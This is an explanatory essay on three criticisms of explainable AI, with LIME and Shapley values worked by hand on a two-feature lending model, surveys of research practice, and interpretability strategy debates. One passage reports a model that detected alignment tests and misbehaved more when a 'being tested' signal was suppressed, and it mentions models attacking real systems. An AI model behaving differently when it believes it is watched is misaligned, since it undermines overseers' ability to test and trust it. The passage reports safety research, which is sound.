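# Three criticisms of explainable AI: unclear goals, weak evaluation, and explanations that are fragile and lack error bars

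## What explainable AI produces and what its critics object to

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for saying why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. These methods are needed because a modern image classifier, for example, is made by a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit past examples. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and the numbers mean little to a reader. An explanation method is an algorithm that takes a trained model, and often one particular input, and returns a simpler description of what the model does.

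Simpler models have less need of separate explanations. Linear regression dates to the early nineteenth century (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020, *Interpretable Machine Learning*), and a person can read its weights directly. Interest in explaining opaque models took off around 2015, after deep neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research into three kinds: building models that are readable by design, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and explaining how a network solves a whole class of problems. The criticisms mostly concern the last two, where the explanation is separate from the model and can therefore fail to match it.

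### A lending model small enough to check

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. Each application is an input, and the facts the model uses from it are its features. The output is a score between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the chance of repayment. The bank lends if the score is 0.5 or above. Real credit models use many features, but this one uses two, both yes-or-no, so the whole model fits in a table.

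| | Late payments on record | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Income below £45,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Income £45,000 or more | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The features interact, because a clean record adds 0.1 to a low-income applicant's score and 0.5 to a high-income applicant's. The example applicant earns £30,000 and has a clean record. Her score is 0.3, so the bank refuses her. Suppose also that a quarter of the bank's past applicants fall into each of the four cells.

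### What the methods return

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its importance to the output. For the refused applicant, income and the payment record each get a score. For an image, the scores usually form a heatmap over the pixels.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who is refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally, they write, the explanation gives the smallest such change. They add that several different changes may each be enough, and that the most helpful one depends on factors such as what the person is able to change.

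Researchers can produce attributions and counterfactuals without looking inside the model. Other methods examine a neural network's internal activity, the numbers its units compute between input and output. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from that activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probes in language research, where the property might be whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the network uses it.

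Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to represent a model's internal activity using only a few active features at a time, hoping that each feature has a meaning people can understand. This representation loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 that used 16 million features. When the autoencoder's version of the activity replaced the original, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

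A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, researchers claim, produces a given behavior. Researchers can look for one by running a language model on "the capital of France is", pasting in one component's activity from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can take that text as an explanation without examining the model's internals. Several studies have found that the text does not entirely match the process that produced the answer.

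### LIME, step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a feature-attribution method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* The idea is that a model too complicated to describe everywhere may still behave almost like a simple linear formula close to one input.

1. Describe the input $x$ as a row of on/off switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch is the presence of a word. For an image, it is a patch of similar pixels, which turns gray when off.
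2. Make many altered copies by turning off random switches. Call a copy's switches $z'$, and the altered text or image itself $z$.
3. Run the original model $f$ on every copy and record the output $f(z)$.
4. Measure how far each copy is from the original, and call this distance $D$. Give the copy the weight $\pi_x(z) = e^{-(D/\sigma)^2}$, so that closer copies count for more. The setting $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls off.
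5. Pick at most $K$ switches with Lasso, a kind of regression that drops weak variables. Then find the coefficients $w$ that make $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - w \cdot z')^2$ as small as possible.
6. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

LIME took under three seconds on a laptop when Ribeiro and colleagues ran it with 5,000 copies on a model made of 1,000 decision trees. It could also find real faults. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation gave heavy weight to the word "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data set. This example is good evidence for the method, partly because anyone can confirm the finding by counting words.

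The lending model shows how much the result depends on the settings. Suppose the refused applicant has two switches, one for income and one for record, and "off" means the opposite value. There are then only four copies, and their scores are the four cells of the table. If $\sigma$ is very large, fitting a linear formula with a constant term gives all four copies equal weight. The income coefficient is then the average score with her income kept, (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25, minus the average with it switched, (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, or −0.40. The same calculation for her record gives +0.30.

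As $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero, the copy with both features switched counts for almost nothing compared with the copies with one switched, so the formula's fit to the other three becomes exact. Income then gets 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.60 and the record gets 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.10. This pair and the earlier one are both correct outputs of LIME for the same model and the same person, but the record matters three-quarters as much as income in the earlier pair and a sixth as much in this one.

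### Shapley values by hand

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, shares out a prediction by a rule from game theory. Start from the average score over all applicants, reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in expected score when it appears. The credit can depend on the order of revealing, so the rule averages over all orders. Write $F$ for the set of features and $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is then

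$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With two features the fraction is always 1/2, and the sum needs only four values of $v$.

- With nothing known, $v$ is the average of the whole table: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45.
- With only her low income known, it is the average of the top row: 0.25.
- With only her clean record known, it is the average of the right-hand column: 0.60.
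- With both known, it is her actual score: 0.30.

| Order of revealing | Credit to income | Credit to record |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then record | 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.25 = +0.05 |
| Record, then income | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 | 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.25 | +0.10 |

The two values add up to −0.15, exactly the gap between her score of 0.30 and the average of 0.45.

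A result from Lundberg and Lee helps to check such sums. They show that for a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. With the features coded as 0 and 1, the lending model is 0.2 + 0.2 × income + 0.1 × record + 0.4 × income × record. Without the last term, which is the interaction, the model is linear, and the formula gives 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10 for income and 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05 for the record. The rest of each Shapley value, −0.15 for income and +0.05 for the record, is that feature's share of the interaction.

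The main argument for this rule is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem assumes that someone has already decided what leaving a feature out means, that is, how to compute $v$. The difficulty of that decision does not show up in the lending example because the features there are independent. When features are correlated, there is more than one way to average over the unknown ones, and the choice changes the scores.

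The result is also easy to misread. The table shows that a higher income would have raised the applicant's score by 0.60, not by the 0.25 that an income score of −0.25 might suggest.

### The three objections and who made them

Critics object that researchers do not specify what question an explanation method answers, and that they seldom test explanations in a way that could show them wrong. Critics also object that explanations change easily and come without any measure of uncertainty.

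The criticism that explainable AI has unclear goals starts with Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Papers at the time routinely called models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton argued that the literature suggested the term was ill-defined, not that everyone agreed on a meaning nobody had written down. Researchers wanted interpretability so that they could trust a model, find clues about causes, be confident that the model would work in new conditions, give human decision-makers useful information, or check for fairness. These aims can differ. An applicant refused a loan may want grounds for an appeal, while the bank may want to know whether its model will still work in a recession, and there is no reason to expect one set of scores to serve both. Lipton also questioned the "right to explanation" then under discussion in Europe, because it was unclear how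 anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized how researchers evaluate interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few features, and then tuned models within that class. Both approaches relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim considered human judgment a fair first test of something meant for humans, but this standard gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples. They proposed matching the evidence to the claim, with three levels of test: real users on the real task, people on a simplified task, and formal measures without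 people. They thought formal measures were most appropriate once human studies had supported the kind of model in question.

The complaint that explanations are fragile and lack error bars comes from several papers. Ribeiro and colleagues had called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" and noted that a user could estimate how well the fitted formula matched the model. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced uncertainty in LIME's output to, among other things, the random copies it draws. A year later, Molnar and colleagues argued that many methods, including Shapley values, compute an explanation from data without reporting how far off it might be. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) listed instability, meaning explanations that differ for the same data and the same model, among the root causes of harm from explanations, and gave credit scoring as an example.

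By 2023 some researchers inside the field had lost patience. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) described a typical paper as one that states that models are black boxes and explanations are necessary, presents some mathematics and attractive pictures, and reports that its method wins on a benchmark created for the paper. Their list of eight misconceptions includes the beliefs that a method needs no purpose and that a benchmark needs no known right answer. They also took up philosophers' point that "explaining" can mean explaining the model or the part of the world that the model describes.

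They disagree with the critics on some points. They think not every paper needs a study with human subjects. They also do not count SHAP or LIME as wrong when someone tricks it into a misleading output, because the method still correctly describes one aspect of the model. In their view, the trick shows how hard the output is to interpret. This is a fair defense of the algorithms, but a weaker defense of a bank that gives the output to an applicant as the reason for her refusal.

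Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, sorted the complaints into four issues: no proper definition of an explanation, no theoretical guarantees, no simple measures of quality, and no evaluation of uncertainty or robustness. These nearly match the three objections. The missing definition is the complaint about unclear goals in mathematical form. The missing guarantees, that the quantity being estimated exists and that the algorithm approaches it as data grow, fall between the complaints about goals and evaluation.

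Newer methods have drawn the same criticism. Sharkey and colleagues, who include many leading researchers on network internals, concede that researchers in their field have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this criticism to probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and written reasoning. It distinguishes four faults: estimates that vary with the data or the random seed, explanations too simple to fit the system, several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and measurements of one quantity reported as evidence for another.

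### How the objections depend on one another

Ghidini calls the missing definition a root cause of the other issues, and the lending model shows why. SHAP scores the effect of the applicant's low income at −0.25, while LIME scores it at −0.40 or −0.60, depending on $\sigma$. SHAP's scores also depend on the comparison group. If she is compared only with approved applicants, all of whom have high incomes and clean records, the starting average is 0.90. Revealing her income lowers it to 0.30 and revealing her record changes nothing, so the scores are −0.60 for income and 0 for her record. Her clean record counted in her favor with the original comparison group but no longer does, even though the model is the same.

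Each of these figures is calculated correctly, but they answer different questions: how she differs from the average applicant, how she differs from successful ones, and what would follow from changing one fact about her. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) make the point about attribution methods in general. These methods are all presented as showing which features are important, but they disagree so much that they cannot all be making the same idea precise. Until someone states the target of the explanation, meaning the exact quantity it is supposed to get right, none of the candidates is the correct answer.

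Nobody can measure an explanation's error without a correct answer to compare it with. A benchmark that took −0.25 as the truth would penalize LIME for reporting −0.60, while one built on single changes to the input would penalize −0.25 instead. Each benchmark's ranking of methods would mostly reflect the question its designer chose.

Error bars have the same problem, because an error bar gives the likely distance from a true value and is meaningful only if that value is. If the bank estimates the SHAP value from a random sample of past applicants and puts a confidence interval around −0.25, more data will narrow the interval. But if the applicant wanted to know how she compared with people who got the loan, the answer is −0.60, and no amount of data will bring the interval near it.

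A researcher can test whether an explanation is stable without first deciding what its scores should be. They can run LIME twice on the same applicant, using different randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, and see whether the scores change. Such variation is a real defect and worth reporting, but it can't reveal an error that every run shares.

Once researchers state what an explanation should measure, much of the remaining work is routine. Ghidini suggests defining an explanation as the expected change in some summary of the model's output when one feature is disturbed. Researchers can then build simulated cases with a known answer, prove that the estimate converges, and compute intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data. But Ghidini does not settle what purpose this quantity should serve, and a precise definition of something no applicant or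 bank wants to know would not meet Lipton's complaint. A precise question can also have several answers that fit the evidence equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as the deepest of its four faults.

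## Unclear goals: what question an explanation answers

Critics argue that an explanation can be right or wrong only as an answer to some question. Researchers publish many explanation methods without saying which question the output is meant to answer. Nobody can then judge whether the output is right, or combine results from different papers, because those papers may address different questions.

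An explanation can be true but useless to someone who asked a different question. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the software read its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car swerved to save a life. To decide who pays for the wall, a court wants to know which rules led to the swerve.

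Even an explanation that seems plainly false is false only as an answer to a particular question. Suppose a method gives a high score to a word that has no effect on the model's output. The score is false only if it means that the word affects the output, in which case it answers the question of which words do.

Asking users whether they are satisfied with an explanation won't establish what question it is meant to answer either. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

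### Explanations as statistics of a model

Bordt and colleagues put the objection in mathematical terms. A statistic reduces something large to a few numbers, as an average reduces a million incomes to one. They treat an explanation as a statistic of the model, which they write as a rule

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k.$$

The rule takes a model $f$, a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}$ and one input $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. In the lending example, $f$ is the four-cell table, $\mathcal{D}$ is the mix of past applicants and $x$ is the refused applicant. SHAP returns two numbers, −0.25 for her income and +0.10 for her record. LIME and counterfactual explanations also fit this form. So do a model's error rate and the usual fairness measures, though few people would call those explanations.

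Fitting the form therefore proves little. Bordt and colleagues say that people can rely on a statistic only if it has an *interpretation*, meaning that it turns an intuitive question into mathematics and the link between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove such a link, because the intuitive question is informal, but there are good arguments for one. Several independent attempts to make an idea precise may turn out to be equivalent, as happened in the 1930s when Turing's machines and two very different formalisms defined the same notion of computability. Or someone may list the properties any acceptable version must have and prove that only one formula has them all.

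Counterfactual explanations do well by this standard. They answer the question of what would need to change for the applicant to get a different decision. Her record is already clean, so she would need a higher income, and a bank employee can confirm this by running the model on the altered application. The answer also clearly applies only to her. A refused applicant with a high income and late payments would need a better record instead.

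The "smallest" change is still somewhat vague, because it depends on how one measures size. With realistic features, someone has to decide how many pounds of income are equivalent to one late payment. But an applicant could understand that choice and argue with it, which is hard to imagine for the settings of most attribution methods.

Different feature attribution methods often score the same prediction very differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, compared popular attribution methods of the time on real data sets, and asked practitioners how they chose when methods conflicted. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners often relied on rules of thumb to choose between them.

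Attribution methods that disagree may each still be meaningful, although Bordt and colleagues are right that they cannot all measure the same thing. The mean and the median of a set of incomes also disagree, and economists use both because they know what each one measures. Attribution methods could be used the same way if their inventors said which kind of importance each one measures. SHAP comes closest, since its uniqueness theorem shows that only one rule for dividing credit among features has a set of required properties. But a person who asks which features were important may not want credit divided.

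When a method has no clear interpretation, people make one up. Bordt and colleagues list several common mistakes, such as assuming that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant. SHAP gives the refused applicant's clean record a score of zero when the comparison group is approved applicants. Yet among high earners, the record determines whether the model outputs 0.4, a refusal, or 0.9, a loan. People also misinterpret statistics that have a clear meaning. Scientists regularly mistake the p-value, which is the probability of data at least this extreme if a hypothesis is true, for the probability that the hypothesis is true.

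They recommend asking which specific questions a method can answer instead of whether it counts as an explanation. They doubt that any single statistic will capture an idea as broad as trust, the stated motive for LIME. They say an auditor who wants to know whether a model is fair should use an existing fairness measure. Explanations might still help a developer work out why the model is unfair.

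### What researchers publish and what practitioners want

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often researchers leave out the question an explanation is meant to answer, using a survey of papers and a survey of people. The project grew out of a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explainable AI. Srinivas (2026), one of the workshop's organizers, recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that they received few papers about applications even though they had asked for them. A favorite among those few used explanations to improve solar cell manufacturing.

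For their survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They give the period as 2023–2024, though their results also include ICLR 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the 617 papers that mainly claimed to study explainability, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

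| What the paper claims to contain | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation method as the main contribution | 77% |
| An experiment showing some concrete practical effect | 76% |
| A test of faithfulness (whether explanations match what the model does) | 56% |
| Mainly mathematical theory | 20% |
| A new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A formal definition of an explainability objective | 11% |
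| A study with human users | 11% |

Even the theoretical papers seldom helped with definitions. When Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at them more closely, the theory usually concerned side issues.

The numbers are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of Gemini's answers by hand, each to one question about one paper. They agreed with 22 of them, or 88%, but the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. Errors matter most for rare answers. If Gemini missed a definition in 12% of the papers and made no other errors about definitions, the share of papers with a definition would be 23%, twice the reported figure but still a small minority.

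A bigger problem is that Gemini checked for a formal mathematical definition, so a paper that stated its question clearly in plain English counted as having none. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. The 11% is good evidence that formal definitions are rare, but it probably understates how many papers have a clear purpose.

The 76% also seems to conflict with their complaint that explanations rarely influence real work. This is partly because the survey recorded claims without judging them, and counted an experiment on finding misleading patterns in data as a practical effect. Srinivas writes that authors often cited high-stakes uses but that real demonstrations were scarce.

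Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and 108 from ACL 2025, a conference on language processing. Formal definitions were even rarer there, appearing in none of the CVPR papers and about 4% of the ACL papers. User studies were more common, appearing in about a fifth of the papers from each conference. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers run more user studies, so it describes research practice in machine learning rather than in all work on explanations.

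Forty-three people answered the survey. Nine respondents had used only models that are readable by design, and the main results cover the other 34, who had used separate explanation methods. Each described a recent project and could choose several answers to most questions.

| Question | Answers from the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| What was the goal? | Understanding patterns in data 59%; increasing trust 59%; debugging or improving the model 53%; complying with regulations 9% |
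| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented 53%; popular 47%; backed by rigorous research 29%; friendly interface for users 24% |
| Did it help? | Significantly 44%; moderately 32%; slightly 15%; not at all 3% |
| What was difficult? | Checking the quality of explanations 44%; understanding results or explaining them to end users 44%; fitting the method into existing work 38%; choosing its parameters 26% |

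Twenty-four of them had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Parameters are hard to choose because the question is not stated. In the lending example, changing LIME's $\sigma$ moved the income score from −0.40 to −0.60, and nobody can say which setting is right without knowing what the score is for. Moshkovitz and colleagues see the same problem in sparse autoencoders, whose users must choose how many features may be active at once.

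The best evidence against the objection is that three-quarters of the respondents said the method had helped significantly or moderately. People apparently benefit from methods whose purpose nobody has clearly defined. Moshkovitz and colleagues advise caution, because people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and because earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanation tools they misunderstood. Another reason for doubt is that trust is a popular goal, and a wrong explanation can increase trust as well as a right one can. Gilpin and colleagues warn of untrustworthy systems that people trust anyway.

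The sample is also small and mostly academic. Twenty-four of the 34 respondents worked at universities and only six in industry, so the survey provides little evidence of how banks or hospitals use these methods.

### The same dispute about network internals

Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism at methods that promise to be useful to someone. They exempt mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of neural networks, when its main goal is scientific understanding. But researchers in that field have been arguing over whether full understanding is the right goal.

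For years, leading teams hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2025 one of those teams, at Google DeepMind, announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal.

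They give as a reason their own work on sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. They judged the autoencoders by how accurately these reproduced a model's internal activity with a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what a lower error made possible. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The team cut back its research on autoencoders even though they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a language model knows facts about a person or thing.

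The Google DeepMind team's example of good practice comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in a set of alignment tests, but it had become good at detecting tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the mechanism, but they had a clear question: how does the model behave when it does not detect a test? The answer is not conclusive because, as the Google DeepMind team notes, the pattern might itself include something related to misbehavior, although the team doubts that this explains the result.

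A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of networks. The team now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalize.

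Testing an explanation tool on a practical task can give it a clear question to answer, even when its training objective does not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the same company in which one copy of a language model learns to describe internal activity in words and another learns to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or readable, so a good reconstruction score alone would be as hard to interpret as Google DeepMind's error figures. But the researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. This is evidence that the descriptions help an auditor, though any single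 description could still be wrong.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, has not given up on fully understanding neural networks, and he thinks the field abandoned that goal because of a mistake. Researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, and their most famous example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they misread the evidence and that most neurons make sense. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If he is right, slow progress so far is a weaker reason to give up on full understanding.

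Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Informed people give figures as far apart as 90% and 0.01%, probably because they are measuring different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose job someone can describe. A person could describe every neuron in a model and still not know how they work together to produce a proof or a lie. Cammarata admits that his percentage depends on what counts as one job. He thinks this matters little, but it does matter for judging progress. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Without a common standard, it is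 hard to tell how much better tools, newer models, and a different idea of what it means to understand a neuron each contributed to the rise to 90%.

### Do researchers need the question first?

One reply to the objection is that methods often come before theory. Deep learning worked well before anyone could explain why, and explanation methods may do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions became measurably more accurate. Explainable AI has no such measure, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion. This is a good answer, and it also shows that the field doesn't need a complete theory, since deep learning advanced with just an agreed way to tell better methods from worse ones.

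The critics are less convincing in response to the claim that quick, informal methods help practitioners now. They argue that careful foundations will bring larger and more lasting gains, which may be true but is a prediction. LIME showed, without a formal definition of importance, that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", and the researchers could easily confirm this lead. The critics' objection is much weaker when an explanation is a lead that someone will check than when it is the final product, such as the reasons a bank sends a rejected applicant.

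Requiring researchers to name a goal too early may also hinder exploration. The Google DeepMind team describes a project supervised by Lindsey that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", the character a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers tried things for a month or two and found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to track this character. The pattern gave them their first testable question, which was whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules without making it less capable. The team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a fixed task. They suggest exploring freely for a limited time, often two weeks, and then looking for a prediction that could turn out wrong.

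That seems a reasonable compromise because the objection concerns what researchers publish. They can start a project without a question as long as they have one by the end.

The most ambitious reply is that understanding is a goal in itself. In response to the Google DeepMind post, one reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. On this view, planning for impact steers researchers away from the most important discoveries. The Google DeepMind team partly agrees. Its members differ over how much basic research the field should do, but they think it should do some and that too many researchers are already drawn to it.

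Newton could not have listed the uses of his work, but he had a question. He wanted to know why bodies move as they do, and observations could have proved him wrong. Likewise, a researcher who studies networks out of curiosity doesn't have to name a user, but still has to say what the finding is about and what would count against it. Bordt and colleagues apply this requirement to work on networks' internals too, and they think such work sometimes meets it, for instance when a probe reads a property with a plain meaning.

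### What would meet the objection

Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a checklist for papers on explainability:

1. **Clear definition.** The paper defines its goal precisely, based on what the explanation is for and who will use it. Work on counterfactuals does this. Work that extracts "human-understandable concepts" without saying what a concept is does not.
2. **Falsifiable claims.** Some experiment could show that the main claim is wrong.
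3. **Faithfulness.** The paper tests whether explanations match the model's behavior, in a way that fits the stated goal. An attractive picture is not a test.
4. **Application.** The paper describes a concrete use in the real world. "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. **Evaluation in context.** People test the method in the setting it is meant for. Where this is impossible, researchers use a substitute measure that they have validated for the task.

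Suppose a method is meant for people whose loan applications a bank has refused. "It names a change that the applicant could make within a year and that would lead the model to approve her" would meet the definition, while "It shows which features mattered" would not. Anyone with access to the model could check whether the change would lead to approval. It also matters whether the applicant could make the change. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can describe the model perfectly and still be useless, for example if it tells someone to change their age. To evaluate the method in context, researchers would have to follow real applicants and see whether they made the change. Decision theory can state such a goal more generally, as how much having the explanation improves someone's choices.

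Srinivas does not want reviewers to use the list as a pass-or-fail test, and he admits that his own papers don't always satisfy it. He is stricter about the second item, saying that authors should consider removing any claim that is not easily falsifiable. The first two items would be enough to answer the complaint about unclear goals. A paper on basic science might reasonably skip the application and the user study.

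The critics disagree about the last item. Moshkovitz and colleagues think an explanation is valuable only if the people it is for can understand it and act on it. Bordt and colleagues expect most explanations, except counterfactuals, to be tools for trained experts, much like other statistics. On their view, if an applicant doesn't understand a SHAP score, that may show only that the bank should not have sent it to her.

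Srinivas also hopes that the field will one day have its own version of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that gave computer vision a shared measure of progress. A single challenge would be hard to reconcile with the objection. Bordt and colleagues observe that nobody would hold a contest between the mean and the median, because they give people different information, and the same goes for SHAP and a counterfactual. A separate contest for each question looks more realistic. One for loan counterfactuals could score each method by the share of refused applicants who made the suggested change and then got the loan.

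## The model or the world: two targets that get confused

Suppose a hospital's AI model diagnoses a man with a rare disease. He has no symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, so his doctor asks why the model gave this diagnosis. She may be asking about the model, and want to know which entries in his record led to this output. Anyone who can run the model can investigate that by changing the entries and seeing what happens. Or she may be asking about the man, and want to know what in his body makes the diagnosis true. That depends on biology, and running the model again won't settle it.

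An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the disease. If the model relies on heart rate, entering a lower heart rate might change the diagnosis, but a drug that slows the patient's heart would not cure the disease. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) names these two aims in its title. The paper addresses a dispute over Shapley values in which each side called its own version the correct one.

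### Two ways to leave out a feature

When features are correlated, Shapley values depend on the method used to fill in the unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

Marginal importance fills in the unknown features with values from people picked at random from the data, whatever the known features are. Conditional importance uses only people who share the known features. If $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_R$ for the remaining features, the two expected outputs are

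$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Marginal and conditional importance are equal when the features are independent, as in the lending example. When the features are dependent, the two can differ, because marginal importance measures how the output would change if someone altered one input and left the others alone, while conditional importance measures how our expectation of the output changes when we learn one feature's value.

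The terms are easy to confuse because papers use them differently. Many papers call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "causal" for another kind, which also accounts for how the features affect one another in the real world. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), "marginal" importance is how much a feature improves prediction by itself, while "conditional" importance is how much it adds once all the other features are known.

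Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal Shapley values with a small example, which can be restated for a bank. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with high incomes and 0 for everyone else. The bank also records who owns a home, but the model does not use this. Half the applicants have high incomes, and they are the only ones who own homes. For an approved applicant, marginal values give +0.5 to income and 0 to home ownership. Conditional values give +0.25 to each, because knowing that an applicant owns a home reveals that her income is high.

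Janzing and colleagues consider it a plain mistake to credit a feature that the model ignores. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish each input from the real feature it records. A person at a keyboard can change the income entry without changing the home entry, even if the two always go together in the real world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but computed marginal ones because they were easier. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations.

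In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland build a version of SHAP that models the dependence between features. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Marginal values are a concern partly because they require the model's output for people who cannot exist. In census data, the procedure can combine "never married" with "husband", as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out. Nothing in training makes the model behave sensibly on such inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows that two models with identical outputs on all realistic data can get different marginal values because their outputs differ on unrealistic data.

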